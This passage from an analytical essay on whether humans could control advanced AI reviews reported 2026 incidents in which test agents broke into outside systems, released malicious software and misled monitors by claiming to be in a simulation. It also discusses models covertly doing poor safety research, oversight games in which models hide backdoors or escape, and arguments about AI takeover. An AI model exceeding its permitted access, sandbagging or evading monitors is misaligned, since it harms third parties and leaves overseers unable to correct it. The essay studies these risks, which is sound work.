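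According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had shut down every run within an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, counting 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

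UK AISI thus contained the activity far faster after its alert than OpenAI did after the alert of 27 June. But it was slow to notice the activity, which had gone on for up to three days, and the alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. In the meantime, the software project's maintainer protected it by refusing the code, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside a sealed environment. Sharp and La Boétie describe this kind of human refusal, though these people did not know they were part of a government test. UK AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on such vigilance.

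The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough as the models improved, a mistake typical of regulators in a fast-moving field. Out-Law reports that it also had not told the agents what they must not do online. The institute has since added security and monitoring to its tests. Its later study of the incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026), argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves.

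### Late, or already failing

One can read these events as good news. In both incidents people regained control, the harm was modest, and the organisations published unflattering accounts of themselves and changed their procedures. Some of the failures were also easy to fix. In a repeat of the test, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. In a simulation that Anthropic based on one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Aviation became safe through a long series of corrections like these, many of them made after fatal crashes. On this reading, the checks worked, though late, and future checks will work faster.

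The record can also be read as showing that institutions were already struggling with systems much weaker than those to come. Their successes are also weak evidence about failures that nobody has found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July the company reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them only by going back through about 141,000 records. A request from outsiders then led to the discovery of a fourth incident. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic's staff found records that the search had missed, and these showed a break-in from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

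Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, because a search that missed many incidents would probably have missed some of the four already known. But the search looked first for signs of internet access, so it could find only failures that left such signs. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they were in its systems. Nobody outside the company developing a model can notice when the model covertly does poor work on safety research, as OpenAI reported in November.

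A model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that review it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its incidents. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst one, in which Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this claim. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) describe the same problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where, if asked directly, it responded that doing so would harm real people. They warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make monitoring harder.

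Anthropic's first explanation had the same problem. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures because, it said, the models believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. Anthropic deserves credit for finding and publishing its own error, but for some weeks the public had an account that was too favorable to the models.

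A faster response helps only when monitors detect an escape. Suppose they catch 95% of serious escapes, which staff stop within an hour, and the rest run for 11 days, as in July. With 20 attempts a year, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If monitors catch 99%, the chance is still 18%. Both probabilities rise as companies run more agents, unless better alignment makes the agents less likely to try to escape. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape a test, and researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

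The record of 2026 supports the modest form of premise 2, because people were able to correct the failures of that summer's models. It gives much less support to the view that institutions had a comfortable safety margin. They missed warnings for weeks, and the harm was small largely because of the goals the agents happened to pursue. A defender of the optimistic reading can fairly answer that most of the missing safeguards already existed and only had to be switched on. But checks depend on people switching them on, and those who failed to do so included OpenAI and UK AISI, which are among the organisations that know most about the danger.

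### Misuse by people

Nobody told the agents in these incidents to attack anyone. People can also deliberately use AI to do harm, even if the AI has no aims of its own and lacks human-level general ability.

Hugging Face first assumed that a criminal was behind the attack, and wondered whether someone had tricked a commercial model into helping or had used an open-weight one with no restrictions. The attack was an accident, but it looked like a crime to the company. The figures from July therefore give a rough idea of what a criminal could do with the same models: more than 17,000 logged events, code running on 41 servers, and control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours, all without a human expert directing the work. A criminal would probably also have chosen a more valuable target than a test's marking scheme.

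Companies try to prevent misuse with filters that refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic believes the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. That estimate and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction both concern models acting on their own initiative. Neither company was testing its safeguards against a person who keeps rewording a request until it gets through. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, and no company can close the user's account or recall the file. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

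Noticing, tracing and correcting also work differently when a person is responsible. Victims of a computer break-in may notice it quickly, but a criminal will try harder than OpenAI's agents did to hide its source. Correction is easier in one way, because someone who tells an AI to break into a company does so knowingly, so Hutchins's doubt about the law no longer applies, and courts know how to punish people. But convicting one user of an open-weight model leaves every other copy in circulation, and for some kinds of misuse, such as releasing an engineered disease, much of the harm would be irreversible before an investigation had properly begun.

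A halt at the threshold would not remove the danger of misuse, because models below the threshold already make it possible. At most, it would delay more capable models while companies fixed their software and governments prepared for attacks using existing ones. Someone mainly worried about misuse therefore has reason to want limits on who can access today's models and on the publication of model parameters, wherever the threshold turns out to be.

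## Whether systems smarter than people could be controlled

In the incidents of 2026, people could still read the agents' records, switch the agents off and retrain the models. Premise 3 is that people couldn't do these things with a system far enough beyond human ability. Aguirre argues for this premise in *Control Inversion* (2025), starting with what controlling such a system would involve.

### Five requirements and three arguments

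Aguirre counts an AI system as under meaningful human control only if it has five properties:

- comprehensibility, so that people can understand what it is doing and why;
- goal modification, so that they can change what it is trying to achieve;
- behavioural boundaries, which it stays within whatever its goal;
- decision override, so that people can reverse a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown.

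Developers have each of these to some degree with current models. They can retrain a model or stop running it, but they only partly understand it, and its boundaries sometimes fail.

He gives three arguments that people could not have all this with a superintelligence. The first is that control is a contest, and people would lose it to a system that is faster, more capable and better at strategy, however tightly they confined it at the start. The second applies even to a system whose aims are perfectly aligned. It would think so much faster and more deeply than people that they couldn't follow its decisions, and approving decisions they couldn't follow would be control in name only. The third is that competition and the savings from delegation would push companies to hand over decisions, so they might not use good methods of control even if they had them.

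He illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed. A year at the company feels like about a week to the boss, and several working weeks pass while the boss sleeps. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that this can go wrong even if nobody is disloyal. Well-meaning staff can't wait for answers, so they find ways around the boss until the company more or less runs itself. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

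The analogy works better for some of the five requirements than for others. A boss that slow can't understand or overrule everyday decisions. But slow people can restrain fast systems by setting limits in advance. Computers trade shares in millionths of a second, and US exchanges automatically pause trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Boundaries and shutdown can work like this however fast the system is, as long as it can't tamper with the mechanism and the mechanism's designers foresaw the kind of trouble it has to catch.

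It is harder to see how people could keep comprehensibility. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people control power partly by contesting it. To do that, they must be able to tell when a use of power is arbitrary, which they can't do if they can't follow the reasons for a decision. Yet people check experts they can't follow. A jury hears an expert from each side, and a patient gets a second opinion. This works because other people with the same expertise can expose a mistake or a lie. With a superintelligence, the second opinion would have to come from another AI system, probably a weaker one that people had more reason to trust.

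### Oversight by weaker systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something. Every model played both roles against the others, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

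1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

They then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once there was nothing left to learn. This pattern appeared in a simple counting game, where two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count and whoever says 21 wins. A player who opens with 1 and then reaches 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so more general ability doesn't help a model that has found this strategy.

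The four games meant to resemble real oversight were harder.

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates the other players one by one | Five villagers discuss who it is and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Reads the debate and picks the right answer | 51.7% |
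| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful function in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Plays the company's monitor | 9.4% |

All four rates are poor, and they get worse as the gap widens. The rate for Debate is much better than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin.

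The estimates describe oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. This is the plan that Aguirre mocked with his fable of the fern. Engels and colleagues show that its prospects depend on who has the advantage when both sides are equally able. Suppose that both gain equally from extra intelligence, that the total gap is D points and that the Guard's advantage at equal ability is a. With n equal stages, oversight succeeds at each one with probability

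1/(1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)),

and overall with that number raised to the power n. If D and a are both 800, a single leap works half the time, two stages work 83% of the time and five work 88% of the time. If the Houdini has a 400-point advantage instead, a single leap works about once in a thousand attempts, and two stages only about once in ten thousand. Going in small steps helps only in a game that already favours the overseer.

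Even if each attempt to control such a system is likely to succeed, repeated attempts make an eventual failure more likely. If each attempt has a probability p of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ. At 10%, it falls below half by the seventh attempt. A developer that took this risk with each new generation of models would reach that point in seven years with yearly releases and in under two with quarterly ones. Estimates of p for superintelligence differ enormously. Engels and colleagues attribute an estimate of 10 to 20% to Amodei and a negligible one to Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, and report that Geoffrey Hinton and Alan Turing thought losing control was the likely outcome.

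These experiments can't settle the disagreement. Engels and colleagues simulated only single stages and calculated the rest, assuming that stages don't affect one another. They told the models to be deceptive, and instructed deception may not resemble deception learned in training. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, so the game partly measures which side writes the more convincing story. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% must come from extending the fitted lines to systems stronger than any tested. More capable models wrote backdoors that worked more often, but they weren't any better at hiding them.

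The slopes of the lines are more informative than the percentages. In three of the four games, extra intelligence helped the Guard more than the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, which is unfortunate because developers badly need AI to check code for hidden flaws.

### The chess analogy

Barten and Meindertsma's comparison with Magnus Carlsen is about skill alone. Their critic brings in material, replying that even a weak player can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen. Chess programs have since shown how skill and material trade off. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, so when it is a queen down it mostly just delays its loss. Some versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, were trained to play with pieces missing. They keep the position complicated and set traps, and in fast games they beat many competent club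 players despite starting without a queen. The same players do better when they have time to think.

Material can make up for a lack of skill, but a stronger player who understands its opponent's weaknesses needs less material than the critic supposed. Models trained on an enormous amount of human writing would probably understand people's weaknesses well.

In the contest that premise 3 describes, people start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations, chip factories and armies. But a chess player sees the whole board and knows that the game has begun, whereas OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents were doing in July. Unlike a chess player, people also give resources to the other side, because AI systems are more useful when they have passwords, money and permission to act.

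People have one large advantage, since they can choose the game. They can try to make their dealings with AI less like chess and more like the race to 21, where extra cleverness stops helping beyond a certain point. Some nuclear power stations send their readings out through a one-way link, with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An AI on the receiving side couldn't send a command back along that link, however intelligent it was. It might still persuade an engineer to connect another cable, so the station's security would also depend on people.

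Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the analogy applies widely, because most tasks aren't like chess. A chess player who calculates further ahead nearly always wins, but much of the outcome of a negotiation or an election depends on chance and on things nobody can know, which limits what extra calculation can add. This argument is plausible for politics but less reassuring about breaking into computers, which resembles chess in that everything that matters is digital and an attacker finds out at once whether a move has worked.

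### A proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no program could reliably contain a superintelligence by checking in advance whether it will do harm.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program, W, that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops. W harms people exactly when T stops, so applying the checker to W would reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would do what Turing proved impossible, so it can't exist.

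The mathematics is sound, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A developer needs a checker that never approves a dangerous program, however many safe ones it also rejects. The same reasoning rules out a perfect program for finding bugs, yet engineers have proved that some particular programs do what their specifications require. They could prove this for seL4, an operating system core with roughly 9,000 lines of code, because they wrote it with the proof in mind.

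Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence contains a program that could run every other program, on input as complex as the state of the world. This is close to assuming the worst case. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is probably uncontrollable, explicitly assumes the worst case in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He studies a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, reasoning that anyone who could control that could control anything easier. But even if nobody can control the hardest system, some easier ones may still be controllable. Yampolskiy writes that the problem of controlling deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, is theoretically solvable.

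Finding a proof can take extraordinary ability, but a short, simple program can check it. The same property makes the race to 21 safe for the weaker side. People could therefore ask an untrusted AI for software together with a proof that the software is safe, and reject any software whose proof fails the check.

Two difficulties remain, neither of which comes from Turing's work. Nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a mathematical specification, and today's models are billions of numbers that nobody arranged with a proof in mind. The seL4 proof took a team about 20 person-years, and that program is tiny by comparison. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems might offer a technical route to controlled superintelligence if developers extended the systems' abilities slowly and with extreme care, but he adds that developers would have to reverse nearly all their present priorities.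 His case is therefore about what companies are building now, and it is more convincing than the proof of impossibility.

### How strong a system would have to be

People could lose control of one AI system without losing control of the world. Bales identifies a gap in the usual argument, which starts from the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems will tend to seek it. Power in this claim means the capacity to get things done, but the argument then moves to power over people. One party can gain the first kind of power without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while everyone else becomes healthier.

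Bales thinks more careful arguments can close the gap, but they need additional premises about the goals of AI systems. A system that only has to advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular share has no reason to seek world domination. One that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might treat every human decision as a small obstacle and every resource as something to acquire. Whether training produces goals of the second sort is an open empirical question. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI with goals of vast scope, and that the existing arguments for expecting this are speculative. He doesn't rule it out, though, and considers the case for human disempowerment relatively strong if the assumptions hold.

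Carlsmith finds a related assumption in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. In his view, the classic arguments of Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky depend heavily on the premise that an AI could take over very easily, by many different routes. A simple inequality shows why this matters so much. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds. Let S be the value that the AI places on success, F the value it places on a failed attempt, and B the value of the best result it could get without trying. An attempt makes sense for the AI only if

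pS + (1 − p)F > B.

If success is nearly certain, the AI needs only a slight preference for ruling the world, and almost any goal can give it one. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has. If the attempt might fail, the preference has to be stronger. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and good behaviour at 60. An attempt then makes sense only if it has more than a 60% chance of working. People could deter such an AI by improving their defences or by making good behaviour more rewarding.

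The number of ways a system could take over also matters. Developers might train it never to lie or kill. If it had a thousand ways to take over, some would probably involve neither. Fairly crude training against those acts might be enough if it had only two or three.

This affects where premise 3 starts to apply. There may be a range of ability in which an AI system is smarter than people but would, or might, still lose a fight against them. In that range, deterrence can help control the system. Carlsmith hopes that people can use systems in this range to improve alignment research and computer security before stronger ones arrive. Deterrence depends on the system judging its chances correctly. An overconfident system might attack and fail, which would be dangerous but also a clear warning.

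### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Some critics think that pausing AI is the wrong way to make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They divide the vague idea of intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it is in a position to change. They argue that people can't easily limit capability but can limit power, using methods that already exist in other industries. These include fail-safes, circuit breakers, audits, and the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, reports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

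*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case for superintelligence in particular. A new superintelligence would know only what people had already discovered. It would have to run experiments to learn more about the physical world, and major breakthroughs would take months or years. If it persuaded someone to give it control of a power grid, the handover would need approvals that take time. The danger therefore depends on how much critical infrastructure people let it control.

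Much of this is right, and it applies to today's models whatever happens once AI surpasses human ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes control as a property of the whole arrangement around a system, so putting a person in the chain of decisions isn't enough to establish it. An organisation with the authority to shut a system down can still be unable to do so if it has no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards.

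The approach is weak because a capable system can gain power it wasn't given. OpenAI's agents took control of Hugging Face's machines even though nobody had given them access. Least privilege protects a company only if its software enforces the limits, and a system that is better at hacking can get past more of them. A persuasive system can also convince the people who grant permissions to give it more. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries* concedes that its methods can't stop an agent that gets around the rules before anyone defends against it and acts as soon as it has control. If premise 3 is right, a system above the threshold would do roughly that.

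Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on slow adoption. They expect the use of AI in safety-critical fields to lag its abilities by decades because regulators and institutions hold it back. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they are too quick to infer from gradual effects that AI resembles past technologies. Since they wrote, airlines and power grids have remained slow to adopt AI, but the leading AI companies have handed most of their programming to it, and a loss of control would most likely begin at those companies.

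### Whether law and trade would bind AI systems

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, would restrain AI systems by giving them legal rights, and so something to lose. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he imagines an AI that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it has no rights, and people can modify it or shut it down at will, it has every reason to hide its goal and try to escape. But an AI that could own property and sign contracts could earn money and buy paperclips. Theft and violence would then put its business at risk, since the authorities could deactivate the AI, so legal rights raise B in the inequality above.

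Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein develop this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would give AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. These rights would allow many small trades, each giving both sides a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein say the rights are "not a panacea" and describe ways catastrophic conflict could still occur.

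A reader of Barnett's essay replied that whatever the law forbids, some AI systems will gain by secretly breaking it. An AI that benefits from owning property might benefit even more from a pandemic, which would not make it ill, and might start one despite a 40% chance of being caught. Barnett answered that people also want different things and mostly live together peacefully, because laws and markets usually give them more to gain by cooperating. The reader thought Barnett underestimated how strongly most people want to fit in, a motive that AI systems may lack.

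Rights may also work against Barnett's plan over time. A system that owns property can buy computers, robots and influence, so the rights that raise B today may later raise p, its chance of a successful takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the legal argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They think a single AI might well dominate all the others, in which case it would need no law. Even if there were many AIs, they could respect one another's property without respecting people's, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's workings, or jointly build a new system to represent them all, and so trust one another in ways that would exclude people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership after AI surpasses human ability to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents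 to obey them. Few people would expect that arrangement to last, even though nobody could say when the mice would lose power.

The comparison exaggerates in one respect, because people, unlike mice, can write contracts and complain when someone breaks them. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868 and has kept its territory among far stronger neighbours, largely because those neighbours benefit from a general respect for borders. But the strong can also keep rules among themselves that leave out the weak. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for recognising one another's claims in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Whether the strong include the weak depends on what they gain by it, just as the success of a strike depends on the workers' leverage.

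Barnett supposes that the paperclip maker in his example is operating at "roughly a human level", where fraud and violence are likely to fail. He expects the first AI systems with aims of their own to be too weak to take over the world. His argument therefore supports premise 2 well, since he describes another way of restraining AI below the threshold. It applies much less to a system that the authorities could not deactivate.

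One commenter on Carlsmith's essay would not be very worried if AI systems lawfully acquired almost all the world's wealth, and says that objecting is like prejudice against non-biological life. That is a reason to care less about premise 3, but it doesn't suggest the premise is false, because people who had lost everything in fair trades would still have lost control.

### Alignment as a substitute for control

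Losing control of an AI system need not be a disaster if its aims are right. A patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon but is usually better off for the operation. Aguirre complains that people confuse alignment with control, and his second argument is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be beyond control. Someone could accept all his claims about control and still expect a good outcome if alignment were reliable.

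Corrigibility, a partial form of alignment, would preserve some control. A corrigible system cooperates when people correct it, retrain it or shut it down, even though it has an incentive to resist. A corrigible superintelligence would stay under its overseers' control even though it could escape, much as an army obeys a government it could overthrow. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* calls it an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible once it is capable enough to resist.

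Even knowing what to ask for may be difficult. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines ants trying to align human beings with what the ants want, in the ants' own terms. An ant might ask for crumbs, but it has no concept of a pesticide or a building permit, which matter far more to the colony's future. Conitzer worries that human concepts may likewise be too limited to guide a superintelligence. The comparison is less troubling if a system can explain a choice in terms people understand and honestly wants to know their answer, but such a system would already have to be largely aligned.

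Evidence from 2026 shows that alignment is improving but is still far too unreliable to replace control. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from about 80% to about 30% in newer models. The test used a situation that had already gone wrong, so the rates in ordinary use are much lower. But a system that nobody can stop would have to behave well in unusual situations too. If each later generation reduced the rate by the same proportion, it would take nine more generations to bring it from 30% to below one in 10,000. Engels and colleagues cite one in 10,000 as the limit US regulators set on the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core.

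How the models failed is as worrying as how often they failed. Mythos 5 could recognise an attack as harmful when asked but often carried it out anyway, so training had evidently taught it what people consider wrong without reliably stopping it from doing those things. OpenAI's models behaved far better with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is welcome, but it means their good behaviour depended on their surroundings, which a system beyond human control might change. The covertly poor work that OpenAI reported in November was on safety research, the work developers would most need AI to do honestly if they wanted to align its successors.

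Researchers found all these failures by reading records, repeating tests and comparing one model with the next, and they could then retrain the models. Each of these steps requires control. If a developer relied on alignment instead and its system turned out to be misaligned, the developer would no longer have the methods everyone has used so far to find and fix such mistakes.

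## How fast the threshold could be crossed, and whether that could be undone

A developer that saw the threshold coming could stop while those methods still worked. Premise 5 is that developers may get little warning before they cross it, and that nobody may be able to go back. Speed matters because institutions take time to react. OpenAI began stopping its tests in July, nearly eight weeks after some of its staff first saw the agents' message board. If a new generation of models arrived every two months, that delay would last almost a whole generation.

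### The intelligence explosion

The idea that AI could improve very suddenly goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

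Good's argument requires only a machine that is good at AI research, though he imagined one that was better than everyone at everything. Aguirre puts the critical point where AI systems match human researchers at AI research, and in 2025 he thought the runaway had arguably begun. A system could reach that point while still being worse than people at many other things.

In a simple model, an explosion requires each generation of AI to develop its successor in less time than the previous generation took. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and however many generations follow, they all fit within 24 months. More generally, if each generation takes r times as long as the last and r is below 1, the total is 12/(1 − r) months. With r at 0.9, the total is ten years, long enough for several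 elections. If r is 1, a new generation appears every year, and if r is above 1, progress slows down.

The model assumes that every generation improves by the same amount and that development time can shrink to nothing. The second assumption can't be right, because training takes time. If no generation can take less than a month, the model produces four generations in 22.5 months and one a month after that. Twelve generations a year would still be much too fast for a parliament to keep up with, even though it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense.

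### What decides whether progress explodes

If the next generation needs m times as much research as the last one did, and the improved AI does s times as much research per month, then r = m/s. If AI becomes twice as productive and the next generation needs 1.5 times as much research, r is 0.75, and all the generations fit within four years. If the next generation instead needs three times as much research, r is 1.5, and each generation takes longer than the last even though AI is doing the research.

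The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that r would stay below 1 for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas get harder to find, and cites economists who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that large increases in computing power tend to produce much smaller increases in performance. Chess programs' ratings, for instance, have risen steadily while the computation they used grew exponentially. The input that improves most slowly can also hold back progress, as can physical limits. He thinks a prediction of such extraordinary growth needs strong evidence, which the classic arguments don't provide.

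The figure about chips is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. The 18-fold rise spanned roughly 20 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the one before. If AI research followed the same pattern and each doubling in efficiency made AI researchers twice as productive, r would be about 0.58, low enough for an explosion. Thorstad's point about performance is stronger because it casts doubt on the assumption that productivity would double. If a doubling in efficiency made AI researchers only 10% more productive, r would be slightly above 1.

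Researchers also need compute, because they usually test an idea by training a model with it. A company that doubled its automated researchers but not its chips would leave them waiting for compute, and new chip factories take years to build. Better-designed experiments would ease the shortage, but nobody knows by how much.

People can be a bottleneck too. If they have to do a tenth of the work at their own speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Choosing which research is worth doing may be part of that tenth. The best model that Baig, Joren and Benton tested was noticeably worse than people at picking the better of two safety proposals.

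### What the laboratories reported in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he hoped for a slowdown, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

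By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human researcher worked, as Long Yue (龙玥) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Until June, they had run for fewer hours than the human researchers worked. Hours are a crude measure, since an agent can spend a day on useless work. The agents also did very little high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on or whether to continue a project. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and perhaps become the new bottleneck. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but the company had also acquired far more compute, so it doesn't attribute the whole increase to the agents. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from 18 November, again describes agents that speed up research but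 perform unevenly.

Engineers at Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company also says that AI can't yet develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable". More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and the best evidence on progress comes from outside the company.

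Between August and October, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

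The two figures, eight times as much code and only twice the pace, suggest strongly diminishing returns to code. If that relationship held, Anthropic would need another eightfold increase to double its pace again. The comparison is rough, since the figures cover different periods and lines of code vary in value, but diminishing returns are what one would expect if something other than programming were holding research back.

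METR's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning.

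The uncertainty greatly affects any extrapolation. Suppose that Anthropic worked at g times its earlier pace in the past year, and that each further block of progress as large as last year's multiplies the pace by g again. The next block then takes 12/g months, the one after that takes 12/g², and all the remaining blocks together take at most 12/(g − 1) months.

| Pace compared with before (g) | Time in which all further progress would fit |
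|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 2.9 | About 6 months |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) similarly concludes from METR's central estimate that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, also thinks Anthropic has already met a condition in its own safety policy. The condition is progress twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" this condition.

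Much depends on whether the acceleration compounds. METR measured a faster pace, but a pace that doubled once and then stayed level would fit its measurement about as well as one that kept rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason to worry about the coming year, but a weaker reason to worry about later years, because some bottlenecks matter only at higher speeds. For example, if people still had to do a tenth of the work themselves, that would barely limit a doubling but would make a twentyfold speed-up impossible.

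By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration in the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

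A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant only that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with the October finding. If other improvements are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal without increasing the overall pace of progress. An executive with new models to promote also has a reason to praise them, so the safety report deserves more weight than his claim. But the report describes one company in October, and METR's study strongly suggests that AI is speeding up research somewhere. An intelligence explosion would require each generation of AI to take less time to develop than the last, and nobody has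 yet shown that this is happening.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Even a slow crossing would be dangerous if people couldn't go back, and several different things might prevent them.

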